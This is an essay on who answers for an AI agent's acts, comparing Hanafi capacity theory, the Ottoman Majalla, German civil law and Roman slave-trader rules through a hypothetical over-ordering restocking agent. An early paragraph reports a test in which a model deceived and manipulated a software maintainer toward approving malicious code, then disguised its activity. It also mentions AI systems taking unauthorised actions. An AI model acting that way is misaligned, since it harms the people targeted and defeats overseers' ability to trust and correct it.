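# Who answers for an AI agent: capacity to bear duties and capacity to act

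## The two capacities and the questions an AI agent raises

Legal capacity is a person's fitness to own, owe, buy, sell, sue or otherwise take part in legal relations. Lawyers in many systems divide it into the capacity to hold rights and owe obligations, and the capacity to perform acts that courts treat as valid, such as making a contract. A newborn has the first but not the second. Jurists of the Hanafi school, one of the four Sunni schools of Islamic law, worked out this distinction in the eleventh century, and the civil codes of continental Europe make a similar one. Software that can place orders and accept prices without anyone checking each step now tests the distinction in a new way, because it does things that look like legal acts but owns and owes nothing.

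### One order, four questions

Suppose a furniture maker puts an AI agent in charge of restocking its workshop. One night the agent orders forty tonnes of oak from a timber yard, ten times the usual amount, and accepts the yard's price. No employee saw or approved the order. The yard cuts the wood and turns away another buyer to do so. In the morning the furniture maker refuses to pay.

The question "Who is responsible?" is too broad to answer because it combines at least four questions. The first is whether the act is valid, which here means whether the order made a contract at all. The second is whose act it is. Lawyers call this attribution, the rule that treats an act as the act of a particular person. The third is who owes compensation for the loss, whether or not there is a contract. The fourth is what property is available to pay it, since a court can name a debtor who owns nothing,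 which leaves the timber yard no better off.

Answering one of these questions does not always settle the others. If the order is void, nobody owes the price, but the yard has still lost its other sale and somebody may have to compensate it. If the order is valid and counts as the furniture maker's own act, the company owes the full price but may be insolvent. A rule that made the agent itself the debtor would settle the third question but not the fourth, since the agent has no money of its own. Even if the software made the contract, it doesn't follow that the software should pay.

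An AI agent here means software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal without a person approving each step. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) collects incidents that show how far such steps can stray. During a cyber-security test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's then unreleased Mythos 5 model researched the people who maintained a piece of software, invented several identities, and tried to manipulate one maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Fourie treats this as anecdotal evidence of instrumental goals, which nobody programmed but which help a system reach its programmed goal. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed other incidents in which systems took unauthorised and sometimes illegal actions outside their test environments. Fourie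 notes that nobody has ascribed those actions to anyone, including the companies and the developers who set up the tests. The case of too much oak is far less serious but raises the same problem.

### The dhimma, or where a debt sits

The capacity to bear duties is called *ahliyyat al-wujub* in Arabic, and it covers rights as well as duties. The capacity to act is called *ahliyyat al-ada*. The *dhimma* ties the capacity to bear duties to a particular person. It is a legal "container" in a person to which debts and obligations attach. Under one Hanafi definition, the dhimma has no physical existence, and jurists presume it as a quality that makes its holder fit for rights and debts.

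Muslim jurists needed the dhimma to explain sales of goods that had not yet been picked out. Someone who buys a particular horse has a right in that horse and can point at it, but someone who buys a hundred sacks of wheat for delivery in the autumn can't point at anything, because nobody has picked out the sacks yet. The jurists were reluctant to let people trade in things that do not exist, so they had to say where the wheat debt was in the meantime, and they put it in the seller's dhimma. Hacak (2023) explains in *İslam Hukukunda Kişi ve Kişilik (Zimmet) Kavramı*, a Turkish study of the legal person in Islamic law, that this is the older sense of the word and that it appears in the work of al-Shafi'i (d. 820), the founder of another of the Sunni schools.

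The dhimma ends at death, when jurists say that it falls into ruin. Its debts then attach to the estate, up to the estate's value, rather than passing into the heirs' dhimmas. Any excess in principle lapses, because nothing is left for it to attach to. A bankrupt person, by contrast, keeps a dhimma and so still owes, even without the means to pay. The dhimma therefore identifies who owes, which is the third question above, but not what the debt can be paid from.

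### Al-Dabusi's change

Before Abu Zayd al-Dabusi (d. 1039), and for a long time alongside him, many legal theorists took the subject of law to be the *mukallaf*, the person of sound mind and sufficient age whom God's commands address. On this view there is only one capacity, the capacity to act, and law is about what competent people do. But jurists in every school accepted rules under which children and the insane inherit property, own it, and owe for what they break, even though the theory did not count them as subjects of law.

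Al-Dabusi made the holder of a dhimma the subject of law, whether or not that person was sane or an adult. On this view, law concerns rights and debts first and acts second. Hacak calls this a revolutionary change and credits al-Dabusi with the earliest surviving theory of legal personality built around the dhimma.

The mechanism is a distinction between owing something and having to perform it now. An earlier Hanafi, al-Jassas (d. 980), had already pointed to the deferred debt: someone who must repay a loan next year owes the money today, even though no payment is due today. Al-Dabusi generalised this, and took it surprisingly far. When the time for prayer arrives, he held, a bare obligation to pray settles in an infant's dhimma just as a debt would, although the infant cannot pray and need not. (Al-Bazdawi, a later Hanafi, held this view of infants and worship for a while and then gave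 it up.)

It was theologically difficult to explain how an infant could owe anything, because obligations come from God's commands and it makes no sense to command someone who cannot understand. Al-Dabusi replied that obligations arise from causes that God has laid down as signs, and that the command comes afterwards. Damaging someone's goods, for example, is a cause that creates a debt in the dhimma, but God addresses the command to perform only to a person who can understand it. As evidence, al-Dabusi pointed out that people acquire obligations even while asleep or unconscious, when they cannot understand a command.

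Not all jurists accepted this view. Al-Samarqandi (d. 1144), himself a Hanafi, thought the capacity to bear duties was a useless notion. Al-Sam'ani, a Shafi'i who wrote a refutation of al-Dabusi, argued that obligation follows from the command, that the command reaches only sane adults, and that cases of anyone else owing things are rare enough to ignore. Hacak finds this argument weak, and it is hard to disagree, because childhood is common. Al-Qarafi (d. 1285) kept the word dhimma but reserved it for competent adults, denying it to both animals and infants.

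Some jurists objected that a guardian who pays for what a child breaks is no different from an owner who pays for what an animal breaks. Courts attach consequences to the animal's behaviour without making the animal a subject of law, and these jurists saw no reason to treat the child differently. Hacak answers that an animal can never be a debtor, whereas the child owes the debt even if someone else pays it. This raises the question of whether the furniture maker is more like the owner of an animal or the guardian of a child. An animal's owner is the only possible debtor, but a child and a guardian are both potential debtors, and which of them owes will matter a good deal if money runs short.

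### What each capacity rests on

*Sex and the Legal Subject* (Seedat, 2013) examines the grounds of the two capacities using *Nur al-Anwar*, a Hanafi textbook by Mulla Jiwan (born 1637), who taught the Mughal emperor Aurangzeb. The textbook is a commentary on a thirteenth-century manual by al-Nasafi, and Deobandi religious schools from India to South Africa still teach it.

Jiwan grounds the capacity to bear duties in a covenant. In the Qur'anic account, God asks all of humanity, before their earthly lives, "Am I not your Lord?", and they say yes. On Jiwan's reading, they thereby accepted God's laws as binding, so every person is born with a dhimma fit for both the obligations they owe and those others owe them. Having a dhimma does not depend on intelligence. Believers and unbelievers both have one, though their religious duties differ. Enslaved people also have one, but in a reduced form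 that matters for the enslaved trader.

Al-Dabusi had used the same covenant, and Hacak identifies a more worldly model behind it. *Dhimma* was also the name of the treaty that let a foreigner from hostile territory live long-term in a Muslim state. Before the treaty, the foreigner was not a subject of the state's law and could neither own nor owe anything under it. The treaty made the foreigner a subject who could do both. But the foreigner was a human being, and al-Dabusi attributed a *dhimma* only to human beings.

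This leaves it unclear whether the idea can be extended to software. Hacak describes a dispute in Western legal philosophy between "legalists", who hold that a person is whatever lawmakers say it is, and "metaphysical realists", who hold that lawmakers must find the persons who already exist, whether by looking for reason, sanctity or the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. The Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen took the legalist view that a person is nothing more than a bundle of rights and duties. The dhimma seems to fit both views. It is defined as a quality that jurists presume, so it seems they could presume it elsewhere, but it is grounded in a covenant to which software was not a party.

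The capacity to act has a much more practical basis. Jiwan derives it from the ability to understand a command, which takes reason, and the ability to carry it out, which takes a body. The capacity is complete when both abilities are sufficient and deficient otherwise. An infant has only the potential for both. The discerning child, who is old enough to understand what a transaction is but has not reached puberty, is still developing. The adult with a mental deficiency has a complete body but a weak mind.

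Nobody can observe the moment at which a mind matures, so Jiwan explains that God, to make things easier, fixed puberty "as when reason most often becomes mature", in Seedat's translation. That is a proxy, and an openly admitted one. (His idea of reason was not a neutral measurement either. He ranks it by social standing, with prophets at the top and women at the bottom, although, as Seedat points out, being female is not among the nineteen impediments to capacity in the classical theory. Sleep, forgetfulness, drunkenness and duress are.)

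The grades come out as follows.

| Person | Capacity to bear duties | Capacity to act |
|---|---|---|
| Foetus | Deficient (rights only) | Absent |
| Infant | Complete | Absent |
| Discerning child | Complete | Deficient |
| Sane adult | Complete | Complete |
| Mentally ill adult | Complete | Absent if insane, deficient if reason is only weakened |

The first row is the least settled. A foetus can stand to inherit or to benefit under a will, but it owes nothing. Some jurists describe this as a deficient dhimma. Others say that a foetus has no dhimma until it is born alive, and that the heirs only hold back a share in case it is. Hacak prefers the second description as technically sounder. Jurists also disagree about the middle grade. Shafi'i jurists recognise only full capacity to act or none. Hanafis put the start of discernment at seven, while most other jurists look at what the individual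 child understands.

Saudi Arabia's modern code keeps the Hanafi-style steps. Under the *Civil Transactions Law* (MISA, 2025, the investment ministry's English text), a child under seven is non-discerning and therefore incompetent, and an older minor is partially incompetent. A person becomes fully competent at eighteen by the Islamic calendar (about seventeen and a half solar years) if they have full mental capacity and no court has restricted their competence.

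The furniture maker's agent fits no row of the table. An infant has a complete dhimma but can do nothing with it, whereas the agent can accept an offer and send a payment instruction but has no dhimma to hold the resulting debt. No row has "absent" on the left and anything else on the right, because Hanafi theory treats legal capacity as arising from the dhimma. Somebody must be able to owe before it makes sense to ask what they can validly do.

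### What a deficient capacity to act allows

Hanafi jurists sort a discerning child's acts by their effect on the child's property. An act that can only benefit the child, such as accepting a gift, is valid immediately, and the child completes the gift by taking delivery. An act that can only harm the child, such as giving property away, is void even if the guardian approves it. Sales, purchases and leases can benefit or harm the child, so they remain pending until the guardian ratifies or rejects them.

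The test depends on the kind of act, not on how the particular bargain turned out. A child who sells a bicycle for twice its value still needs the guardian's approval, because sales as a class can lose money. The rule is fairly easy to apply because no one has to value the bicycle.

By analogy, the oak order would be a mixed act. It would bind nobody until the furniture maker ratified it, and the refusal to pay would make it void. This has some appeal as a design for AI agents, since it lets a limited actor do useful things while someone competent keeps a veto. But the veto would protect a different party. A guardian's veto protects the child's property. An AI agent has no property to protect, so the veto would protect the deployer (the company that put the agent to work) and leave the loss with the timber yard, which has already cut the wood. The furniture maker also chose to use an agent,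 while a child has no choice about being a child.

### The civil-code pairs, and capacity for fault

German lawyers call the capacity to bear duties *Rechtsfähigkeit* and the capacity to act *Geschäftsfähigkeit*. The French terms are *capacité de jouissance* (capacity to enjoy rights) and *capacité d'exercice* (capacity to exercise them). Turkey's Civil Code, which belongs to the same family, makes the same distinction. Article 8, which Hacak quotes, gives every human being the capacity for rights. Article 9 lets a person with the capacity to act acquire rights and go into debt by their own actions, according to the English text from EGM, Turkey's pension monitoring centre. Article 10 grants that capacity to every adult who is able to discern and is not under a restriction.

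Hacak considers al-Dabusi's theory identical to the continental one and finds the resemblance striking, though it is not evidence of borrowing. Some details match as well. In German law, too, a child under seven cannot make a valid contract. A minor aged seven to seventeen can enter alone into a transaction that brings only a legal advantage, but generally needs a parent's consent, before or after the fact, for an ordinary purchase.

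The main difference is the source of the capacity to bear duties. Under a civil code, lawmakers grant it by statute, without needing a covenant. They have long granted it to companies and foundations as well as to humans because, in Hacak's account of the Turkish reasoning, people die and some purposes need a holder that lasts longer. So in a civil-law country, the objection that an AI agent is not human doesn't settle much, since a company isn't human either. The argument has to be about whether a new kind of legal person would do any good.

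English-language writers use different terms for this distinction. Fourie separates legal personhood, the status of being able to bear rights and duties, from legal agency, the ability to create rights and duties through one's own actions. Children, for example, have legal personhood but less legal agency. Fourie keeps both concepts apart from *moral* agency, which concerns inner motives, so that one can ask whether an AI system's act should count in law without first deciding whether the system has intentions in any deep sense. That seems right as far as it goes, since a vending machine's sale counts in law without any inquiry into the machine's motives.

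Capacity for fault, in German *Deliktsfähigkeit*, is a further capacity. It means being able to be blamed in law for a wrongful act, and the German code tests it separately. A fourteen-year-old who cannot buy a motorcycle without a parent's consent can still be to blame for setting fire to a barn. Children under seven are never to blame. From seven to seventeen, blame depends on whether the child had the insight to recognise responsibility for the act, which is different from being able to judge a bargain. Hanafi rules on damaged property mostly avoid the question of fault because the damage itself creates the debt, so even a small child can owe compensation.

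If compensation depends on fault, the timber yard has to find a human or a company whose carelessness let the order through. Perhaps the furniture maker set no spending limit, or perhaps the developer sold an agent that misreads quantities. If damage alone is enough, the yard does not have to show carelessness, but it still needs a debtor with a dhimma or its civil-code equivalent. Whether the oak order was the furniture maker's act depends on rules about acting for others, which are separate from the rules on whether the agent can make a contract or owe a debt.

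## A child who damages property: owing without being able to act

A two-year-old wanders into a neighbour's workshop and pulls a shelf of glassware onto the floor. Under Hanafi law, the child now owes the neighbour for the glass, even though a child that young cannot make a valid sale. The rule is easiest to see in the Majalla, the civil code that an Ottoman commission began to issue in 1869. The commission put Hanafi law into articles so that judges not trained in the classical treatises could apply it. The article numbers and wording here follow the *Ottoman Civil Code*, an English translation based on the work of C. A. Hooper.

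### Who pays for the glass

Under Article 916, a minor who destroys someone's property pays for it out of the minor's own property. If the minor owns nothing, payment waits until the minor can afford it. The owner cannot claim from the child's guardian (the "tutor" in the translation). So if a toddler who owns nothing breaks a neighbour's glass, the neighbour has a valid claim but may wait twenty years for the money.

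Article 960 puts the two capacities side by side. It covers interdicted people, whom the law bars from dealing with their own property. Their sales and purchases are invalid, but they must immediately make good any loss they cause. The example in the article is a young person "of imperfect understanding", someone who, by the definition in Article 943, does not grasp that selling a thing means losing it. Article 979 puts people who are continuously insane in the same position. ("Immediately" sits a little awkwardly with the postponement in Article 916. Probably the debt is due at once, so that a rich infant pays now, and only a lack of money delays it.)

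The child can owe for the glass but not for a purchase because a sale depends on what the parties mean by their words, so it matters whether they were able to mean them. Liability for breaking the glass doesn't depend on what anyone meant. Under Articles 912 to 914 of the Majalla, adults pay for what they destroy by accident, for what they slip and fall on, and for what they destroy in the belief that it is their own. If an adult's state of mind makes no difference, an infant's need not either. The debt requires an act, a loss and a dhimma to hold it, and the infant has had a complete dhimma since birth.

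There is an obvious religious objection. In a well-known saying, the Prophet counts children, along with sleepers and the insane, among those whose actions God does not record. A Malaysian religious authority took up this objection when someone asked who pays for things that a very young child breaks on purpose. In its reply, the Mufti of Federal Territory's Office, in *Damages for Goods Broken by Children Who Are Not Yet Mumayyiz*, explained that the saying removes sin and punishment. Compensation is another matter, because it is the right of whoever owned the broken thing. (*Mumayyiz* means discerning.)

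Sitiris and Busari (2024), in *The Legal Capacity (al-Ahliyyah) of Artificial Intelligence from an Islamic Jurisprudential Perspective*, write that an underage child is not responsible for financial damage and that the guardian "might be held responsible". Under the Majalla, both claims are wrong, because the child is responsible and the guardian is not. They may be carrying over a point from their preceding discussion of blood money, the compensation for killing or injuring someone, from which they exempt children. Even that exemption is open to dispute, since the mufti's office quotes a Shafi'i commentary under which children owe for lives as well as for property.

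Under Article 983 of the Majalla, a guardian who hands property to a minor before anyone has shown that the minor is mature must replace it if the minor loses or destroys it. The guardian is liable for their own mistake in handing it over. The rule protects the child's property and does not compensate a neighbour whose property the child damages.

Still, the "might" in Sitiris and Busari is a fair guide to what many people now expect. The Mufti of Federal Territory's Office quotes the classical rule that a guardian has no obligation to pay, but concludes that parents should pay anyway, because small children rarely own anything and parents are supposed to watch them. A court in Abu Dhabi went further and ordered a guardian to pay Dhs74,081 (about $20,000) after a minor son stole a car and wrecked it, according to Gulf Today's *Minor without driving licence steals car, totals it in Abu Dhabi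 accident* (2025). This is understandable, because the car's owner wants to be paid by somebody who has money today. The Hanafi drafters knew that too, but they still did not make the guardian's property liable.

### Alms on an orphan's money

The same reasoning appears in an old dispute over whether a rich orphan owes *zakat*, the yearly alms tax on a Muslim's wealth. Hanafi jurists hold that children do not owe it, but most jurists of the other Sunni schools hold that they do and that the guardian must pay it from the child's property.

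*Orphans' Property and the Judicial Treasury in Medieval Islam* (Metzger, 2023) describes treasuries in medieval Cairo and Damascus where judges kept orphans' property and lent it at interest. The treasuries grew large enough to fund military campaigns. Early jurists had already disagreed about whether alms were due on orphans' property, and in Cairo the Hanafis raised the question again about the money in the treasury.

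Nearly everyone in this dispute agrees that an orphan can owe things, but they disagree about what kind of obligation the alms tax is. If it is worship, like prayer, its point is the believer's own obedience, which an infant cannot offer and a guardian cannot supply by paying. If it is a share of the property that belongs to the poor, it is much more like compensation for broken glass, because the poor are equally well off whoever pays. A Hanafi, who treats the tax as worship, can therefore consistently hold an infant liable for the glass but not for alms. An actor with no understanding can sensibly owe something only if someone else's performance would be just as good. Compensation easily meets that condition, whether an infant or software owes it.

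### Bulls, wells and stable doors

Suppose a goat knocked over the glass. A goat has neither capacity, so it cannot be the debtor. Under Article 94 of the Majalla, nobody else is liable for damage an animal does of its own accord, so the neighbour gets nothing unless a person did something wrong.

Several articles set out what counts as wrong. Under Article 929, an owner who watches the animal eat someone's property and does nothing must pay for the damage. The owner of a bull that gores or a dog that bites must also pay if a local inhabitant has warned the owner to tie it up and the owner lets it loose anyway. An owner who brings an animal onto someone's land without permission pays for any damage it does there, even if the owner is not nearby (Article 931), but an owner whose animal breaks loose and wanders in does not.

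The rules are stricter for riders. If a horse tramples something, the law treats the rider as having destroyed it directly. On the public highway, a rider pays for collisions and for blows from the horse's head or forefeet, but not for a kick from its hind legs or a swish of its tail, which Article 932 treats as unavoidable. A rider who cannot hold a horse that refuses the bit is not responsible.

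Liability here depends on control, which is reasonable for horses but rather worrying for software. A deployer who closely supervises an AI agent would be liable for nearly all the damage it does, as a rider is, while a deployer whose agent has slipped its controls would be liable for none, like the rider of a bolting horse. The rule about warnings is more promising. AI companies have disclosed that their systems sometimes take unauthorised actions, and a deployer who has read such a disclosure is in much the same position as an owner who has been warned that his bull is dangerous.

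Other legal systems have assigned the loss differently. Sitiris and Busari cite a tradition in which a camel got into a walled garden and spoiled it. The Prophet ruled that gardeners must guard their gardens by day and that the owners of livestock pay for damage done at night. Scholars explained that people there customarily worked in their gardens by day and penned their animals at night, so each side answered for the hours when it could reasonably keep watch. Some ancient Greek cities put the animal on trial. Forster and Rieder (2021), in *Roboter als Rechtssubjekte* (robots as legal subjects), mention a law on Salamis under which a pig that ravaged crops had its teeth broken out. Classical Roman jurists preferred to let the victim sue the owner.

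The Majalla's animal rules rest on a general distinction between direct and indirect causes. Someone who destroys a thing directly pays even without meaning to (Article 92), but someone who causes the damage indirectly pays only if they acted "intentionally" (Article 93). The later articles are looser. Article 924 requires only that the act was unjustified. A person who digs a well in the public highway without permission pays for an animal that falls in, although the digger presumably wished it no harm, while a person who digs on private land does not pay. If somebody else drives the animal into the well, that person pays and the digger does not (Article 90).

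The oak order destroyed nothing, so suppose the furniture maker's agent also steers a driverless forklift and crushes a neighbour's stock. If the agent were a legal person, it would be the direct cause of the damage, and on the logic of Article 90 the furniture maker would not be liable, because it only set the agent going. The neighbour could then claim only against an agent with no money. Making the agent a debtor could therefore hurt the people the change is supposed to help, unless lawmakers also kept the deployer liable.

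Article 925 excuses someone who indirectly caused damage only when "some other person" directly destroys the thing, and the agent is not currently a person. The forklift is closer to an example in Article 922, where someone opens a neighbour's stable door and has to pay for the animal that runs away, even though it left on its own. By analogy, the agent's choice of route would not excuse a furniture maker that had wrongly let it loose. But the neighbour would still have to show that letting it loose was wrong, and running a forklift in one's own warehouse looks more like digging a well on one's own land.

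### Blame and supervision in German law

A German infant can owe debts too. Under section 1 of the German Civil Code, legal capacity begins at the completion of birth (LawEuro, *Title 1. Natural persons, consumers, entrepreneurs*, English text), so a baby can inherit a house along with its mortgage. Yet a toddler who breaks the neighbour's glass ordinarily owes nothing, because German law usually requires fault for compensation.

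Section 828 of the German Civil Code (*BGB*) exempts children under seven from responsibility for damage they cause. It also exempts children aged seven to nine from responsibility for accidents involving motor vehicles and railways, unless they meant to cause the injury. So a nine-year-old can be at fault for breaking a window but not for running in front of a car. Capacity for fault therefore depends on the setting as well as the child's mind, which seems a sensible way to think about software that does one task well and another badly.

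The neighbour can seek compensation from the parents instead. Under section 832, which LawEuro also gives in English, a person with a legal duty to supervise a minor must compensate for damage that the minor unlawfully causes. Parents are liable for their own supervision, so they owe nothing if they can prove that they supervised properly or that the damage would have happened even with proper supervision. This is close to the reverse of the Majalla, where the child pays and the guardian does not.

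If the parents did supervise properly, the neighbour usually bears the loss. The one narrow exception is section 829, which lets a court make a blameless child pay if fairness requires it and no supervisor can be made to pay. The court considers above all what each side can afford, and must leave the child enough to live on. A rich toddler can therefore be made to pay for the glass, much as a toddler under Ottoman law would have been, and German lawyers call the provision the "millionaires' section".

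Forster and Rieder see a difficulty in basing liability for AI systems on the user's fault, because a user who cannot influence or control an autonomous robot is hard to blame for what it does. One alternative is to apply section 833, which makes the keeper of an animal liable without fault, by analogy. German courts have resisted extending liability without fault in this way because they regard it as an exception. Forster and Rieder report that the legal scholar Herbert Zech thinks the analogy is possible under existing law but rejects it, partly because private users cannot really master an AI system, and partly because the second sentence of section 833 lets the keeper of a working animal avoid liability by showing due care. If a restocking agent is comparable to any animal, it is a working one, so the neighbour might still have to argue about the furniture maker's carelessness even if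 the analogy succeeded.

### What an AI agent lacks

Under the Majalla, the toddler owes for the glass despite not understanding what he did. This defeats the common argument that software cannot owe anything because it does not understand what it is doing. In German law, the argument works against claims based on the agent's own fault, but it does not rule out the agent ever being a debtor, since the baby can owe the mortgage without understanding it.

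The real obstacles are that an AI agent has no dhimma and no property. Lawmakers in a civil-code country could remove the first obstacle by statute, but the rules on damaged property do not settle whether Islamic law could do the same.

The second obstacle would remain even then. Postponing an infant's debt makes sense because infants grow up, and most of them eventually earn or inherit something. An agent that its deployer replaces next spring will do neither, so a postponed claim would be worthless to the neighbour. Forster and Rieder recount a Greek case in which a defendant with no mind did pay. Landowners in Ionian Asia Minor sued a river that had flooded their land. The river lost, and the fares people paid to cross it covered the fine.

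## The merchant slave: acting validly with limited means to pay

In Hanafi law, a merchant slave (*al-abd al-madhun*) was an enslaved person whose owner had permitted them to do business. Unlike a small child, who can owe but cannot trade, the merchant slave could do both, and their contracts were as valid as a free merchant's. But the merchant slave owned nothing, so anyone who sold to them on credit had the timber yard's problem of where the money would come from. Hanafi jurists worked out a detailed answer, and several writers on AI have borrowed either that answer or a similar one from Roman law.

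Merchant slaves could handle large sums. Akyüz and Hacak's Turkish study of the merchant slave, *İslâm Hukukunda Ticari Bir Figür Olarak Tacir Köle (el-Abdu’l-Me’zûn)* (2025), repeats a report that the Prophet's uncle al-Abbas had twenty of them in the market, each with 10,000 dirhams of capital. A sheep cost five to ten dirhams at the time, so each slave's capital would have bought at least a thousand.

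### What the owner's permission did

An enslaved person could not make a binding contract without the owner's permission, though Hanafi jurists did not attribute this to any defect of mind. Al-Sarakhsi (d. 1090), who wrote one of the school's largest treatises, held that slavery leaves a person's ability to transact intact and that only the owner's property right stands in the way. A supplier who could claim against an enslaved person's earnings or sale price would be taking property from the owner. By giving permission, the owner gave up that protection, and the enslaved person's existing capacity to act took effect. Ibn al-Humam (d. 1457) traced this capacity to the enslaved person's power of speech and discerning mind.

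An owner could give an enslaved person permission to trade without stating it. Demanding regular payments gave permission, because the person could only find the money by trading. According to *Mukhtaṣar al-Qudūrī* (2010), the English translation of an eleventh-century Hanafi manual by al-Quduri, telling the person "pay me a thousand and you will be free" also gave permission. Sending someone out for bread or a particular garment was just an errand and gave no wider power. An AI agent that chooses its own suppliers and quantities looks more like the permitted trader than like someone sent out for bread.

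A permitted trader could do whatever trade normally requires. He could buy and sell, take on unlimited debt, hire staff (including free people), and bring or defend a commercial lawsuit. He could also do business with his own owner, and Hanafis treated a purchase at the ordinary price as a real sale between two parties. Permission did not extend to family matters such as marriage. Women could receive it too, and a guardian could give similar permission to a discerning child, though the purpose was for the child to learn to trade rather than to make money.

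The owner could withdraw permission at any time. Hanafis required a public announcement both when he granted it and when he withdrew it, so suppliers had a chance to find out whether the slave could still make a binding contract.

### Whose business it was

Most Hanafis concluded that the trader acted for himself, and that he and his owner were separate persons in commercial matters while the permission lasted. Zufar, an early Hanafi, disagreed and, like the Shafi'is and the Hanbalis, treated permission as a kind of agency. On their view the permission did not loosen slavery's restrictions on the trader, so he was carrying on the owner's business, the earnings were the owner's, and (for Shafi'is at least) the two could not trade with each other.

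The Malikis, the fourth Sunni school, were close to the Hanafis on how broad the permission was and on the need to announce it, but closer to the Shafi'is on debts. In his 1988 survey for Encyclopaedia Iranica, *BARDA and BARDA-DĀRI vi. Regulations Governing Slavery in Islamic Jurisprudence*, Hamid Algar finds that Shi'i jurists agreed with the Hanafis, except that they let the owner demand a fixed share of the slave's earnings.

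On Akyüz and Hacak's account, the Shafi'is held the agency view but still placed the debt in the trader's dhimma, even though the business was the owner's. This differs from ordinary agency, where the agent's debts fall on the principal (the person on whose behalf the agent acts). In the oak order, they would attribute the act to the owner but have the trader owe the debt. A legal system can therefore attribute an act to one person and put the debt on another, so a supplier needs to know both whose act it is and who owes before giving credit.

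### Where the creditors could look for payment

In Hanafi law, a merchant slave's trading debt attached both to his dhimma and to specific property, which gave his creditors something close to a security over that property. A free merchant's debt attaches only to the dhimma, so the creditor has no hold on any particular property. The jurists treated the slave's debt differently because a claim on the dhimma alone was worth very little when the debtor could not earn for himself until he was freed and, as Ibn al-Humam observed, might never be.

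The creditors first sought payment from the trader's earnings and trading capital. Their claims came ahead of the owner's, and once the debts were large enough to use up all of this property, the owner had no more right to it than a stranger. Asked about such a case, Çatalcalı Ali Efendi, an Ottoman chief mufti, answered that the owner could not take any of the earnings.

If the earnings and capital did not cover the debts, the creditors could have a court sell the trader and divide the price. Jurists called the trader's sale value *raqaba* (literally "neck"). Any remaining debt stayed in the trader's dhimma, and the creditors could claim it only if he became free. Akyüz and Hacak think such claims were almost impossible to collect, because an indebted slave was unlikely to gain freedom.

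In their example, an owner supplies 20,000 dirhams of capital to a slave trading on his behalf, who would himself sell for 4,000. The trader buys dates for 40,000 dirhams from two suppliers, paying half in cash and owing each supplier 10,000. On the road, thieves take some of the dates and the rest spoil. The capital is spent and the trader has no earnings, so the suppliers have the court sell him. Each receives 2,000 dirhams and is still owed 8,000. The owner does not owe the remaining 16,000. That debt stays with the trader when he moves to his next household.

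The owner has lost 24,000 dirhams, counting the capital and the trader, and could not have lost more whatever the trader had bought. The suppliers have received the same sum for dates priced at 40,000. The trader is worst off, with a new owner and a debt of 16,000 dirhams for dates that rotted or that other people stole.

Shafi'i law gives a different result on the same facts. In Akyüz and Hacak's account, the creditors could take any trading goods and earnings but could not have the trader sold, and the owner was not liable. The date suppliers would get nothing for now. Shafi'i jurists justified this by arguing that anyone who dealt with a permitted trader knew and accepted the risk.

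Encyclopaedia Iranica describes the same school differently. There the owner receives whatever the trader earns and "is also responsible for the debts", which on its face would let the suppliers collect the whole 20,000 from him. Akyüz and Hacak's version is probably the safer one, since they rely on specific passages in two major Shafi'i works and report the reasoning behind the rule, whereas Algar deals with the point in a single sentence. The sentence may mean only that the debts come out of trading property, which Shafi'is regard as the owner's anyway. But the difference matters a lot to the date suppliers:

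| Rule | Suppliers recover now | Debt left for after freedom | Owner's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanafi | 4,000 | 16,000 | 24,000 |
| Shafi'i, if the owner is not liable | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Shafi'i, if the owner is liable | 20,000 | 0 | 40,000 |

Akyüz and Hacak argue that the Hanafi rule encouraged trade. If creditors had no claim on the trader's sale value, they say, the owner would have profited without risk and people would have avoided dealing with merchant slaves. The claim about risk is overstated, because the owner could still have lost the capital, but it is plausible that people would have stayed away. Akyüz and Hacak suggest this also explains why Hanafi books discuss the merchant slave at such length and the other schools' books only briefly. That is a guess, and records of actual trade would be better evidence than the length of the books.

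Akyüz and Hacak also compare the arrangement to a modern company. The trader, like the company, owed every debt in full, while the owner, like a shareholder, could lose only what was already in the business. The Islamic Fiqh Academy, an international body of jurists, approved companies with limited liability because the people who deal with them know about the limit. This reasoning is close to the Shafi'i argument from consent. Akyüz and Hacak conclude that the merchant slave is an early case of limited liability but not a clear case of separate legal personality.

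### When the trader caused harm

Consent can't justify a limit when the trader injures a passer-by or destroys a stranger's goods, because the victim never chose to deal with him. Hanafi jurists had a separate rule for these cases, which applied to any enslaved person, with or without permission to trade. The claim attached to the wrongdoer's sale value. The owner could either pay the compensation or give up the wrongdoer and owe nothing more, even if the damage was greater. If a trader worth 4,000 dirhams burned down a stranger's warehouse worth 10,000, his owner could give him up, and the warehouse's owner would bear the remaining loss of 6,000.

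Encyclopaedia Iranica describes a similar choice for the owner over blood money, but adds that handing over the wrongdoer may count as "full or part payment", which suggests the owner sometimes still owed a balance. Algar is summarising several schools there, so this need not contradict the Hanafi limit.

The rule protects victims better than the rule for children, under which a guardian's own property is never at risk for what the child breaks. It also fits a machine with a resale price fairly well. A furniture maker whose driverless forklift had crushed a neighbour's stock would have to pay for the stock or hand over the forklift. But the limit on the owner's liability depends on what the machine is worth, which has little to do with how much damage it can do, so a company could lower that limit by buying cheaper forklifts. The rule works even less well for software with no body, since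 the furniture maker could hand over a copy of its restocking agent and keep using the original.

### The Roman peculium and the six actions

Roman owners also put enslaved people in charge of businesses, and suppliers at first had almost no protection. Heine and Quintavalla (2023), in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*, explain that under the old civil law a contract bound only the parties who made it. The owner was not a party to the slave's contracts, and suppliers could not sue the slave. Owners could therefore keep the profits of a deal and ignore its obligations, although they did have to answer for wrongs the slave committed. Suppliers became reluctant to do business with other people's slaves.

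The praetors, the magistrates in charge of litigation, responded by gradually introducing six actions against the owner. Three made the owner liable in full. One covered an owner who had put a slave in command of a ship, and another covered an owner who had appointed a slave to manage a shop or other business. In both cases the owner answered only for dealings within the scope of the appointment. The third covered a particular transaction that the owner had ordered in advance or ratified afterwards.

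The other three actions limited what the owner had to pay. The best known, the *actio de peculio*, limited liability to the value of the *peculium*, a fund that the owner let the slave manage. The fund still legally belonged to the owner, so Roman lawyers could treat it as separate without making the slave a legal person. Another action let a supplier recover whatever benefit the owner had received from the deal. The last dealt with owners who took advantage of their position. Normally an owner could deduct what the slave owed him before the other creditors received anything from the peculium. But an owner who knew that the slave was trading with the stock of the peculium lost this privilege and had to share that stock proportionally with the other creditors. Under Hanafi law, by contrast, the owner was paid only after the creditors.

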